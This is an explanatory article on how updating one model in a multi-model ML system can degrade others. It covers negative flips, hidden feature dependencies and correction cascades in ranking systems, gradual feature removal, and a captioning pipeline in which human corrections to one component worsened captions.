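# Component entanglement and downstream regression when one model in a machine learning system is updated

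## What it means for learned components to be entangled

Components of a machine learning system are entangled when changing one changes how well another works. Many AI systems chain several learned models, with one model's output serving as another's input, and engineers usually retrain or replace these models one at a time. A new model can make fewer errors than its predecessor on its own test set and still make the system perform worse, because other components had adapted to the old model's behavior. Machine learning researchers call a loss of performance after an update a regression, a term borrowed from software engineering and unrelated to the statistical method of the same name.

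### A system drawn as a graph

A company might use three models to check expense receipts for fraud. A text reader turns a photograph of the receipt into text, a category model sorts the text by kind of spending, and a fraud model uses both the text and the category to estimate how likely the receipt is to be fake. We can draw this system with a point for each model and an arrow wherever one model's output is another's input. Two arrows leave the text reader, and one runs from the category model to the fraud model. The drawing is a directed acyclic graph, which means that every arrow has a direction and no chain of arrows returns to its starting point. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes machine learning systems this way, and *TextResNet* (2026) does the same for systems of language-model agents and tools, where the arrows carry passages of text.

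An upstream model produces output that another model or program uses as input, and a downstream model takes another model's output as input. The category model is both, since it uses the text reader's output and the fraud model uses its output. A consumer is anything that uses a model's output, including downstream models, ordinary programs, stored files and people.

Write $x$ for one receipt, $v$ for the text reader and $w$ for the fraud model, and leave the category model aside. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, the fraud model's output is

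$$f_w(x) = w\left(x^{(w)}, f_v(x)\right)$$

where $f_v(x)$ is the text and $x^{(w)}$ is whatever the fraud model takes from the receipt directly. If a new text reader $v'$ replaces $v$, the second argument can change although the receipt has not. A team can run its fraud model on the same thousand receipts before and after the update, and the model will in effect face a different test.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a catalogue of hidden dependencies by engineers at Google, calls the general principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input to a model change, the weight the model puts on all its other inputs may change too. The paper extends the principle to adding or removing inputs and to changes in learning settings, the selection of training data and almost anything else that can be adjusted.

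The slogan does not specify the size or direction of the effect. A better upstream model often improves the models downstream of it, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, but it is not guaranteed to.

The formula also separates an update from a change in the outside world. An update replaces $v$. When shops redesign their receipts or fraudsters find new tricks, $x$ changes and the models stay the same. Sculley and colleagues treat this drift as a maintenance problem of its own. It can harm a system with only one model, so it is different from entanglement. A team that updates a model can run the old and new versions side by side on the same inputs and can often restore the old one, but it can do neither with a change in the outside world. When a team retrains a model because the world has changed, the retraining is still a separate event with its own effects on the models downstream.

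### Why a learned model has no full specification to keep

Ordinary software has the same graph structure, and programmers replace parts of it all the time. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, use the example of a tax program with three modules that compute a person's taxable income, compute deductions, and write out the return. Each module has a specification, a description that determines whether its output is correct for any valid input. A programmer can rewrite the deductions module without touching the others, as long as the new version meets its specification. Fixing a bug in one module should never make the whole program less correct, though it may expose an existing bug elsewhere that the first had masked.

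Nobody can write such a description for the text reader. Engineers train a model when they cannot state the desired behaviour as rules, so they have a set of examples and a score instead of a specification. A score of 95% shows how many errors the model makes on those examples, but not which inputs it gets wrong, what the wrong answers look like, or how its confidence relates to its chance of being right. A fraud model trained on the text reader's output can come to depend on all three, so two text readers with the same score may be poor substitutes for each other.

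Builders can still specify part of a learned component's interface. The text reader's builders can promise that it will always return a string of characters, and the builders of a language-model component can require output in a fixed format. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a description of what a task should accomplish from a description of how to verify the result. The instruction "solve $x^3 - x = 0$" supplies both, since anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. A prompt in everyday language often supplies neither precisely. Fixed output formats help, but as Stoica and colleagues observe, they typically constrain the syntax of an answer and leave its meaning open. A new model can therefore pass every format check and still behave in ways the rest of the system wasn't built to handle.

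The contrast with ordinary software is one of degree, as Kästner and colleagues acknowledge. Most real specifications are informal or unwritten, and modules that work correctly alone can clash in combination. They describe two plugins for a blogging program, one of which replaces the code "[:weather:]" while the other turns ":]" into a smiling face. If the plugins run in the wrong order, they garble the post. A programmer who finds this clash can explain it in a sentence and fix it by changing the order. But when two learned models clash, the cause may lie in thousands of fitted parameters in each model and may have no short explanation.

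Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, used the term "component entanglement" for a condition in which components influence one another closely and the boundaries between their responsibilities are unclear. It can arise when builders tune a component to suppress the errors of the component before it, and the tuning does damage once those errors are gone. In a case study of software teams at Microsoft, Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019), in *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, described how entanglement affects the way teams work together. Companies like to give separate modules to separate teams so that the teams need to discuss only the interface. With learned models, retraining one team's model can change the effectiveness of another's even when their code is completely separate, so the teams still have to collaborate closely.

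### Frozen, retrained and unretrainable consumers

What an update does to a system depends heavily on what happens next to the consumers of the updated model.

Often the downstream model stays as it was when the upstream model is updated, which is the frozen downstream case. Sculley and colleagues describe its typical failure, in which the downstream model has learned to compensate for a systematic error in the upstream signal. Suppose the old text reader assigns a confidence of 0.9 to readings that are right only 70% of the time. The fraud model learns from its training data to treat 0.9 as about a 70% chance of being right. The text reader's team then corrects the scores, so these readings now get 0.7. The frozen fraud model still applies the discount it learned, so it treats 0.7 as a much lower chance and starts to flag good receipts, even though the upstream scores have improved.

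*Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026), a study of deployed systems, reports that teams sped up their work considerably by swapping one model, such as the document retriever, while freezing the language model, because they could isolate the effect of a single change. However, a bad result from such a test could mean either that the new model is worse for the purpose or only that the downstream model needs to adjust to it.

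Retraining the downstream model on the new upstream outputs helps to tell these apart. The retrained fraud model can learn what 0.7 now means, so the mismatch should go away. But retraining often isn't possible. The upstream model may belong to a cloud provider and have hundreds or thousands of downstream models, some of which may be updated much less often. For the same reasons, it is even harder to train all the models together, so that errors at the end of the chain are used to correct the models at the start. Retraining may also fail to fix the problem. Suppose the new text reader tends to "correct" odd spellings, so that a fake "Nlke" on a receipt comes out as "Nike". The misspelling was evidence of fraud, and if the fraud model can't get it from another source, retraining cannot bring it back. Wu and colleagues call an update self-defeating when it improves a model by its own measure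 but makes a downstream model worse, even after the downstream model is retrained.

Some components that use a model's output are not trained at all. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a finance department that keeps a manually written blacklist of spoofed company names, such as "G00gle llc." with two zeros. Engineers then retrain the model that reads the receipts on a larger and noisier collection of handwriting in which zeros are often mislabeled. Its overall accuracy improves, and the department believes it has a better model. But the model now reads the fake name as "Google llc.", which is not on the blacklist, so the receipt goes through.

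Parsers, the programs that pull particular fields out of a model's text, are in the same position as the blacklist. So are thresholds set by hand, such as the score above which a mail program treats a message as spam. Sculley and colleagues warn that the old threshold may be invalid as soon as the model updates.

Search services commonly store an index of embeddings, one for each item. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent an item, with similar items getting similar lists. A new model will generally give the same item a different list, so its lists can't be meaningfully compared with the old ones. The service must then recompute the whole index, unless the builders trained the new model to be backward compatible, meaning that existing consumers can use it without being changed. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026), a study of what happens when one search model replaces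 another, traces backward-compatible training to work from 2020.

People also consume a model's outputs. Someone who works with a model for months learns when to trust it. Srivastava and colleagues cite earlier findings that a more accurate version can break this trust by making errors that the previous version did not. The person can relearn when to trust the model, but mostly by running into the new errors.

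### Negative flips and two ways to count them

In all of these cases it matters which items a model gets wrong. Updates are usually measured by an average score over a whole test set, which hides this because gains and losses on single items cancel. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, a study of image classifiers, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) proposed counting the losses separately. A negative flip is an input that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse.

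Take a test set of 1,000 items on which the old model is right 800 times and the new one 830 times.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 760 | 40 (negative flips) |
| **Old model wrong** | 70 (positive flips) | 130 |

The aggregate score rises from 80% to 83% because the new model gains 70 correct answers and loses 40. The negative flip rate can be measured over all inputs (40 out of 1,000, or 4%) or over only the inputs that the old model got right (40 out of 800, or 5%). The first rate equals the second multiplied by the old model's accuracy (here 5% × 0.8), so the two are close when the old model was good and far apart when it was poor.

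Published work uses both denominators under the same name. Yan and colleagues divide by all inputs, while Irankhah and Arif divide by the inputs the old system got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), which studies language models, also divides by the old system's successes. The choice can double the figure. In one of Irankhah and Arif's comparisons, a keyword search method found a relevant passage for 306 of 648 financial questions. Its neural replacement found one for 462 but lost 28 of the original 306, which is 4.3% of all the questions and 9.2% of the old successes. The second figure is more useful to someone who relies on the existing system, because it is the chance that something that used to work has stopped working.

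Updates with the same net gain can differ a good deal in their losses. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives a toy example of two updates with the same net effect on ten items, one with a single negative flip and the other with three. Flips can occur even when the design and data stay the same. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier, trained on the same images from different random starting points. Both were right on 78.3% of the test images, yet they differed on 10.4% of them. If gains and losses balance, swapping one copy for the other produces negative flips on 5.2% of all images and leaves the aggregate score unchanged. Srivastava and colleagues saw the same effect in a far simpler model of credit risk, where a second training run on identical data preserved on average 94.5% of the first run's correct answers. Some of the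 flips after any update therefore come from ordinary training noise, so a flip rate is more informative when compared with the rate that retraining alone would cause.

Srivastava and colleagues also measure the share of the new model's errors that the old model made too. In the table it is 130 out of 170, so nearly a quarter of the new model's errors are new to every consumer. This measure matters most when the new model is very accurate. If it errs on only 10 items in 1,000 and the old model had all 10 right, the negative flip rate over all inputs is only 1%, but every remaining error is new, and the safeguards consumers built around the old errors may catch none of them.

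A flip count taken at the upstream model is only indirect evidence about the system. Some flips fall on items that the downstream model never uses. The downstream model can also get worse without any upstream flips, as happened when the confidence scores were corrected but every reading stayed the same.

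## Ranking systems with hidden data and feature dependencies

A ranking system selects and orders the ads, search results or videos a person sees, usually by predicting how likely the person is to click on each candidate. Engineers call the inputs features or signals, and a large system may use thousands of them. Some are simple facts, such as the country a request comes from, but others are the outputs of other models. *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy et al., 2024) describes how Meta predicts people's responses to ads using features supplied by hundreds of data pipelines, along with other models.

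Sculley and colleagues based their 2015 catalogue on experience with live systems at Google. They treat hidden dependencies as technical debt, a programmers' metaphor for the extra work that building something quickly creates later. The paper contains no experiments and no count of how often an update did damage, and they concede that technical debt has no strict metric. Engineers at Meta, Pinterest and Google have since published measurements relevant to several of the paper's warnings.

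### Signals that change without notice

Sculley and colleagues call a signal unstable when its behavior changes over time. Often the signal comes from a model that retrains on new data, or from a table that software recomputes, such as one that sorts words into topics. A signal can also be unstable when one team owns it and another owns the model that uses it, because the signal's owners may update it at any time.

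Improving a model can still do harm, as when the text reader's team corrected its confidence scores in the receipt example. With click rates, we can calculate the size of the harm. Vishnampet and colleagues define a click model's calibration as the number of clicks it predicts divided by the number that occur, so the ideal value is 1. Suppose an upstream model predicts a click rate of 8% for a group of ads that people click 4% of the time, which gives it a calibration of 2. A downstream model multiplies this prediction by a weight learned from past clicks. The weight is 4/8, or 0.5, so the downstream model correctly predicts 4%.

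The upstream team then fixes its model, and the signal drops to 4%. The frozen downstream model still halves it and predicts 2%. If the system ranks ads by expected revenue, it now values an ad that earns $1 per click at 2 cents per showing instead of 4. That ad then ranks below any ad valued at 3 cents whose estimate did not change.

Retraining removes the fault. On data gathered after the correction, the best weight is 4/4, or 1, and the prediction returns to 4%. The repair is complete because the correction changed only the scale of the signal and destroyed no information. It does depend on having enough new data, however. If half the training examples still carry the old 8%, the weight that minimizes squared error is

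$$\frac{8 \times 4 + 4 \times 4}{8^2 + 4^2} = 0.6$$

and the prediction for current ads rises only to 2.4%.

| | Signal | Learned weight | Downstream prediction (true rate 4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 8% | 0.5 | 4% |
| After it, downstream model frozen | 4% | 0.5 | 2% |
| Retrained on half old, half new data | 4% | 0.6 | 2.4% |
| Retrained on new data only | 4% | 1 | 4% |

The downstream team could avoid the drop by keeping a frozen copy of the old signal until it has tested the new one. Sculley and colleagues recommend this but note that the copy goes stale (a frozen table of word topics, for example, will lack new words) and that someone has to maintain several versions of the same signal.

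A frozen copy of a signal helps only if the team using it knows of the dependency and the team producing it does too. Models often write their predictions to files or logs that any engineer in the company can read. An engineer may feed a column of click rates from there into another model without telling the team that produces it. The paper calls such a model an undeclared consumer. The upstream team can't warn the model's owners of a change or include the model in a test, and once the team suspects that such consumers exist, every change becomes riskier to make. Meta (2024) describes the same problem from the downstream side, where the cause of a bad ad prediction is hard to find because it may lie several systems upstream.

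The proposed remedy is to restrict access, or to require a formal agreement on what the signal will provide. Either would slow down engineers who could previously just read the file. A company can also keep a register of who uses each signal. Compilers trace dependencies between pieces of code automatically, but dependencies on data need special tools. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan et al., 2013) describes one that Google built for its ad system. Engineers annotate each signal, learning platforms report which signals they use, and automatic checks follow the whole tree of dependencies. When someone retires a signal, the tool can list the models that still need it. According to an earlier version of the technical-debt paper, the tool let one team safely delete thousands of lines of feature code every quarter. However, engineers have to do the annotation, and the register misses any consumer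 that doesn't report to it.

### Corrections built on corrections

Besides coupling models by accident through undeclared consumers, teams couple them on purpose. Suppose a company has a model that predicts clicks on desktop computers and now needs one for phones. A quick solution is to train a small model that takes the desktop prediction as input and learns to correct it. Another team may then build a correction for tablets on top of the phone model. Sculley and colleagues call this a correction cascade and warn that it can create an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one model more accurate makes the system worse.

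Suppose the desktop model predicts a 7% click rate for some ads whose true rate is 5% on desktops and 4% on phones. The phone model has learned to subtract 3 points from the desktop prediction, so it correctly predicts 4%. If the desktop team then corrects its model to predict 5%, the phone model still subtracts 3 points and predicts 2%, and the tablet model starts from that wrong figure. Anyone who tests the new desktop model in the full system will see worse results on phones and tablets, and will have a good reason to withdraw it. The teams could fix this by retraining the models in order, starting with the phone model, but each would have to wait for data from the one before it.

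*Lightweight Ranking Heads* (Girija, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes YouTube's recommendation system, in which downstream models learn from the logged predictions of a large ranking model. When engineers add a new kind of prediction to the ranking model, only the few experiments that run the new version log it, so data for the downstream model accumulates slowly. An experiment involving both models took 24 days, of which 17 passed before the joint test could start. Launching the new prediction for everyone took another two to three months, because every experimental version of the ranking model had to adopt it first.

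The solution was to attach small add-on predictors to all the ranking models at once, from one shared configuration. The whole experiment then took 11 days. The add-ons were slightly less accurate for common events. On clicks, the AUC (the chance of scoring a random clicked item above a random unclicked one) was 0.772 for the add-on, against 0.781 for a predictor trained with the full model.

The add-ons can't alter the layers of the ranking model that its other predictors share. When the engineers removed this restriction in a test, the AUC of the existing click predictor fell from 0.7767 to 0.7704. This is a small but direct measurement, within a single model, of the principle that changing anything changes everything. The timings show that coupling between stages causes substantial delay even when engineers handle it correctly, but they don't show how often an uncoordinated update does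 damage.

Sculley and colleagues prefer to avoid the cascade. A team can give the original model extra features, such as the type of device, so that it learns every case itself, or build a separate model for phones. They describe a related risk in systems that average several models. Making one model more accurate can make the average worse if its remaining errors coincide more with those of the others.

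### Feedback through users and markets

Retraining depends on sound data, but a ranking system influences its own data because people can only click on what it shows them. Vishnampet and colleagues describe how a single faulty feature can distort this data. The fault raises the predicted click rate of some ads, so the system shows them more often, and people click on them less than predicted. These showings become training data for the next version of the model, which learns from a set of ads that the system would never have chosen without the fault. The damage can therefore continue after the fault is gone.

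A team can weaken this loop by choosing some items at random or by setting aside data selected without the model. However, some people will then see items that the system ranks lower.

Sculley and colleagues consider hidden feedback loops harder to deal with. In these, two systems affect each other through the outside world. One system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. If the first system improves, people click differently on the reviews, and the second system learns from those clicks. The two systems can belong to different companies. For example, a bug in one investment firm's trading model can change prices, which changes how a rival's model behaves.

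No register of dependencies would list such a link, because neither system uses the other's output. The remaining option is to monitor the results. The paper suggests comparing the average prediction with the average outcome, separately for different slices of the data, and limiting automatic actions such as bids. In the click-rate example, the comparison would work well because the gap between a predicted 2% and an observed 4% is easy to notice. However, a useless model that always predicts the average would also pass this check.

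### Features that contribute almost nothing

Inputs that a model hardly needs can be among the most dangerous. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a company that replaces its product numbering scheme and, to ease the transition, keeps both the old and the new numbers as features. New products get only a new number, but many old products have both, and the model still relies on the old numbers for some of them. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, which causes problems for the people who maintain the system because the model has lost a feature it still uses.

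Such features build up in several ways. Legacy features were useful until newer ones made them redundant, and no one noticed the change. Bundled features were added together because the group improved the model and a deadline left no time to test each one. Other features improve accuracy too little to justify the added complexity. Correlated features are harder to spot. When two features move together but only one causes the outcome, many learning methods give both equal weight or favor the wrong one, and the model fails if the correlation later breaks.

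As a remedy, the paper proposes regularly retraining the model with each feature left out in turn, which takes 111 extra training runs for a model with 111 features. The test can also miss the importance of two features that carry the same information, because leaving out either one doesn't hurt performance, even though leaving out both may hurt it a lot.

At Pinterest, Arun, Ren and colleagues (2026) judged that retraining a model once per feature would take too much compute for daily use. In *FORTE*, they instead shuffle a feature's values in the existing model and check whether its predictions get worse. On one ranking model, they found 189 groups of features that they could shuffle one at a time without lowering the AUC. The individual effects added up to an improvement of 6.55%, but shuffling all the groups together gave only 3.08%. When they added the groups to the shuffle one by one,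 176 of the additions had some effect, and 68 of those lowered the AUC because features that had seemed useless began to matter once others were shuffled.

Pinterest then tested removing features from a search model that had 111. Versions without 32, 48 and 59 features all passed every offline test after retraining. In live tests, the version without 59 made a secondary measure worse, so Pinterest launched the one without 48. That single bad result could be chance. The launched version dropped 43% of the model's features with no detected loss in search relevance, which supports the claim that features of little value accumulate. Before permanently deleting a feature's data, the FORTE system also searches for other models that use the feature, a step that was missing in the product-number example.

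Features that matter little to a model can still do harm when they change. Vishnampet and colleagues tested this by corrupting the inputs of an ad model at Meta. Doubling one numerical feature lowered the average prediction by 0.78%, and cubing one lowered it by 7.28%. The largest drop among their tests involving upstream models came from two embedding features that had mattered little to the model. A fault in their encoding made the vectors about 30,000 times longer, and the average prediction fell by 8.81%. Blanking out features of below-median importance had a much smaller effect, moving the prediction by 0.12% on average and never by more than 1%. Because the tests used severe faults, they show how sensitive a frozen model can be but provide little evidence about the effect of an ordinary update.

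### Removing features gradually

Losing a feature that a model relies on is serious, so teams usually train a new version of the model without the feature before switching it off. At Meta this can take three to six months, because the work has to fit into the schedule for new model versions. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to skip the wait on the company's ad-ranking platform.

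The method relies on these models training continuously on fresh data. Software between the feature and the model blanks out the feature on a small share of requests and increases that share every day. If the share grows by 2 percentage points a day, the feature is gone after 50 days. The system logs the blanked values and trains on them, so the model always learns from the same inputs it used to make its predictions. The model can gradually shift weight to other features. Engineers can restore the feature at any time by changing a setting.

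Di and colleagues compared fading features out with switching them off all at once. They tracked normalized entropy, a model's prediction error divided by the error of always guessing the average click rate, so lower is better. In offline simulations, abrupt removal raised this error by as much as 0.10% a day in one setting, and fading cut the rise to 0.05%. Fading also roughly halved the rise for other features and models. In a live test with the top 50 sparse features (those with a huge number of possible values, such as item IDs), abrupt removal reduced online performance by 0.83% during the rollout, and fading reduced it by 0.37%. After the abrupt removal, the model needed 7 to 10 billion additional training examples to recover.

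This is good evidence that a model that can adapt is harmed less by a slow change than by a sudden one. Some of the remaining 0.37% may be the value of the information in the features, which would be lost on any schedule. The test compared fading with abrupt removal from a live model, so it doesn't show that fading works as well as the slower procedure of retraining first. Meta has used fading for 275 features since 2024, and the team estimates that this avoided about 140 full retrainings. They caution that removing a feature with strong interactions may still require a full retraining, since even a small reduction can have a disproportionate effect.

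Fading can also replace a signal, by phasing out the old feature while phasing in the new one. In the click-rate example, the corrected signal would have to enter as a separate input. The downstream model could then learn a weight of 1 for it and keep the weight of 0.5 for the old signal. If the two signals shared one input, the model could not distinguish an old 8% from a corrected 8%, and it would learn the same compromise as it did on the mixed training data. The live test covered only removal, so the benefit for replacements is plausible but less well supported.

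### How often production models change

How much this matters depends on how often models feed other models and how often they change. *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021) examines four months of records from 3,000 pipelines at Google. A pipeline is the series of steps that takes in data, trains a model, checks it and puts it into use. Together these pipelines trained more than 450,000 models for products such as advertising, maps and video recommendations.

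The study describes chaining, the use of one model to generate data for another, as "increasingly common" but gives no count. Its pipeline records also end when a model goes into use, so they cannot show whether undeclared consumers elsewhere in the company use the model's output.

The figures on retraining are much firmer. Pipelines trained an average of seven models a day, though most trained about one and 1.12% trained more than 100. Only one in four or five new models went into use, and these releases were about 40 hours apart on average. The training code was unchanged from the previous run in roughly 85% of cases. Most new versions therefore came from new data rather than an engineer's edit, so there may have been nobody to announce that a signal was about to change.

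About half the pipelines included steps that check the data or block models with poor scores from being deployed. Meta similarly tests every new version of its ad models on data kept out of training, and credits this with cutting corrupted versions by 74% in two years. Such checks catch broken models, but they would not have stopped the upstream team's correction from 8% to 4%, because the new version was better by the upstream model's own measure.

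## An image-captioning pipeline whose parts were corrected one at a time

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar, Horvitz and Kossmann estimated how much a whole system would gain from improving one of its components, without first building a better model. They paid people to correct the component's output by hand, ran the rest of the system on the corrected version, and had people rate the result. The system wrote captions for photographs, and some of the corrections made its captions worse.

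### The system and the corrections

*From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back* (Fang, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the system, a chain of three models built at Microsoft. The first, a word detector, lists words likely to belong in a photograph's caption and gives each a score between 0 and 1. Its vocabulary is the 1,000 most common words in the training captions. The second, a language model, turns the list into 500 candidate sentences without access to the photograph. It chooses each word based on the previous few words and the listed words it has not yet used, which makes it far simpler than today's language models. The third, a reranker, compares the candidates with the photograph and picks one.

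Nushi and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to correct each component's output on 1,000 photographs. Workers corrected the detector by looking at the photograph and adding or removing words, with separate tasks for objects and activities. They corrected the language model by reading its leading candidate captions without seeing the photograph and marking those that were ungrammatical or made no sense, which the researchers then deleted. They corrected the reranker by choosing the best of its top ten captions. When correcting several components together, workers corrected each one after it had run on the corrected output of the one before. A caption counted as satisfactory if most raters gave it 4 or 5 out of 5. All the corrections and ratings cost at most $1,850.

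| Output corrected | Accuracy (1–5) | Language (1–5) | Common sense (0–1) | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.67 | 4.51 | 0.957 | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 4.05 | 4.51 | 0.947 | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 3.68 | 4.43 | 0.940 | 57.1% |
| Detector, both | 4.04 | 4.43 | 0.942 | 68.0% |
| Language model | 3.71 | 4.63 | 0.982 | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 4.15 | 4.63 | 0.988 | 73.6% |
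| All three components | 4.45 | 4.66 | 0.998 | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected improvements to the detector to help more than improvements to the reranker, but the reranker improvements helped more. Part of the reranker's advantage is that it is the last component, so nothing downstream can spoil a correction to it. The correction also consisted of people choosing captions for other people to rate. Workers could delete the language model's bad sentences but couldn't write new ones, so the 59.3% is weak evidence of what a better language model would achieve.

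The corrections also helped one another. For 19.2% of the photographs, most workers found no suitable caption among the reranker's ten, so better choosing alone could have satisfied raters on about 81% at most. Correcting everything reached 86.9%, because the earlier corrections gave the reranker better sentences to choose from. Suppose instead that each correction had removed the same fraction of the unsatisfactory captions whether or not the others were in place. The unsatisfactory share would then have been

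$$42.2\% \times \frac{32.0}{42.2} \times \frac{40.7}{42.2} \times \frac{26.4}{42.2} \approx 19.3\%$$

but the actual figure was 13.1%. A team that tested each correction only on its own would have underestimated what they could do together.

Almost all of the detector's gain came from deleting words. Removals alone raised the satisfactory share to 66.8%, while additions alone raised it to 58.5%. This makes sense because only 44% of the objects on the original lists belonged there by the workers' standard, compared with 80% of the activities.

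Correcting activities seems to have made the captions slightly worse. The share rated satisfactory fell by 0.7 points when workers corrected only activities, and it was 1.1 points lower when they corrected both objects and activities than when they corrected objects alone. These are differences of 7 and 11 photographs, and the paper reports no significance tests. A net loss of 7 would be distinguishable from chance only if about a dozen captions or fewer had changed status, counting changes in both directions. The fall in the language rating is stronger evidence, because it occurred in both runs that included activity corrections but not when workers corrected only objects. One corrected list led to the caption "A woman holding an office".

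Correcting the detector also slightly lowered the ratings of captions that were already satisfactory. The rise from 57.8% to 68.0% is therefore a net figure that probably includes negative flips, which the paper doesn't count.

### The teddy bear with glasses

Nushi and colleagues use the term "non-monotonic error" for cases where a component's output improves but the system's output gets worse. Their example is a photograph of a keyboard and a teddy bear wearing glasses. The detector listed "teddy", "computer", "bear", "wearing", "keyboard" and "glasses", and the system produced the caption "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". Because the photograph showed no computer, workers removed that word, and the scores of the other five rose to 1.0. The new caption described "a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear", although the photograph showed no person.

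According to the researchers, the language model gave "a bear wearing glasses" a low probability, so it added a person to the caption. This is plausible because Fang and colleagues built the model to favor sentences that use all the listed words, and the score of "glasses" had just risen from 0.63 to 1.0. The model could also add common words that weren't on the list. It was trained on human captions paired with the detector's lists, and it learned separate weights for phrases ending in listed words and phrases ending in unlisted ones, so those weights reflect how often the old detector missed words.

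Suppose, using invented numbers, that when a caption mentions a teddy bear and glasses, a person is wearing the glasses 50 times as often as the bear is. Suppose also that the detector misses one person in five and never lists a person who isn't there. If "person" is missing from the list, the odds still favor a person by 50 × 0.2, or 10 to 1. But if careful workers have checked the list and overlook only one person in 1,000, the odds become 50 × 0.001 = 0.05, or 20 to 1 in favor of the bear. The same list now supports the opposite conclusion, and a frozen language model can't adjust for this change.

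On this reading, the language model had adapted to the detector's mistakes. Its preference for likely scenes was useful while the lists were unreliable, and Fang and colleagues intended it to help filter out false detections. That preference became harmful when the list was right and the scene was unusual. The jump in scores may also have contributed, since the language model used the scores as an input and had learned from scores in the detector's usual range. A run with corrected words and the original scores would help separate the two causes, but the paper reports no such run.

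In other cases the later components couldn't use better input. For one photograph of an unusual scene with a horse, the detector had correctly listed "horse" from the start, but none of the language model's sentences described what was happening. For another, the missing word was "guitar", which wasn't in the system's vocabulary.

### What retraining might have changed

In all of these results, the downstream models were frozen and the corrections were close to perfect. A real update would remove only some of the detector's errors and might add new ones. Nushi and colleagues suggest simulating this by applying only some of the workers' corrections, but they didn't try it.

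Other captioning research from the same period suggests what retraining could do. In *Oracle Performance for Visual Captioning*, Yao, Ballas and colleagues (2015) trained language models on word lists taken from human captions, in effect assuming a perfect detector. Existing systems performed well below these models, and the researchers concluded that the visual step needed more work, which is closer to what the designers of the Microsoft system had believed. The two results are compatible because a perfect detector may help a language model trained for it much more than one trained on a poor detector.

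Wu, Shen and colleagues (2015), in *What Value Do Explicit High Level Concepts Have in Vision to Language Problems?*, compared two versions of a caption generator, one using predicted words and the other using true words. The true words raised BLEU-4, a measure of four-word sequences shared with human captions, from 0.31 to 0.40. Correcting the detector in the frozen Microsoft system had raised BLEU-4 only from 0.294 to 0.295, but the contrast is exaggerated because the true words came from the same kind of human captions used for scoring. On CIDEr, another measure of similarity to human captions, the gains were 14% for Wu and colleagues' generator and 7% for the Microsoft system. The comparison suggests that retraining would have helped, but it can't show how much because the systems also differ. Some regressions elsewhere have persisted after retraining.

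The pipeline's age limits how far the percentages apply today. Wu, Shen and colleagues note that by 2015 most new captioning systems skipped the word list and went directly from image features to text. But later systems can still fail to benefit from an improved component. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, studied chains of calls to language models. They found that improving a step often improves the whole system, and a method based on this beat the best single model by 5 to 70 percentage points across six tasks. They acknowledge that improving a step sometimes doesn't help. In one artificial test, the first step found a question in a long table and the second answered it. GPT-4o mini initially did both steps. Replacing it in the first step with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found every question, gave no improvement. Accuracy reached 100%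 only when Gemini 1.5 Pro also took over the second step. This failure is milder than the teddy-bear case, where the output got worse.

### Assigning blame by running the system again

The captioning system also produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake" for a photograph with no blender. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57. The language model generated the sentence but ranked it 108th of 500, and the reranker then selected it. All three components contributed to the error, and better output from any one of them might have prevented it.

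*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes failures that any one of several repairs would fix from failures that need several repairs at once. The blender case was probably the first kind, and the table-question test was the second. Ranking components by blame can't show this difference, but running the system with different combinations of corrections can.

Cheaper methods try to identify the faulty model without correcting anything. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) distorts the input to a chain of vision models and checks whether each model's output changes more than it should. It then calculates how often each model fails this check in the runs where the system fails. This needs no human answers, but it measures association, so repairing a model that often fails the check may still do little for the system.

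For systems of language-model agents, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. This definition applies the logic of the captioning experiment to a single run. When language models tried to identify that step in a hand-built agent system, the best method was right only 8.77% of the time. *DoVer* (2025) instead tests each diagnosis by changing the suspected step and continuing the run.

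Rerunning an agent is harder than rerunning a captioning pipeline, because the agent's environment has to be restored too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored saved states of a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies agreed with each other in all 24 states tested, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined the failures, and restoring it removed every difference. The test used a fixed script with no language model, and none of the differences changed the final score. Still, a team that gets a different result after changing one step should first check that an unchanged rerun reproduces the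 original result.

### The software-engineering reading

Kästner and colleagues use the teddy bear to argue that composing learned models is an extreme form of feature interaction, an old problem in software engineering. The two blogging plugins that garbled a post interacted in this way. Engineers couldn't foresee every such clash, so they learned to keep features apart where possible and add general rules for resolving conflicts. If several parts of a self-driving car request different speeds, for example, the car can always take the lowest.

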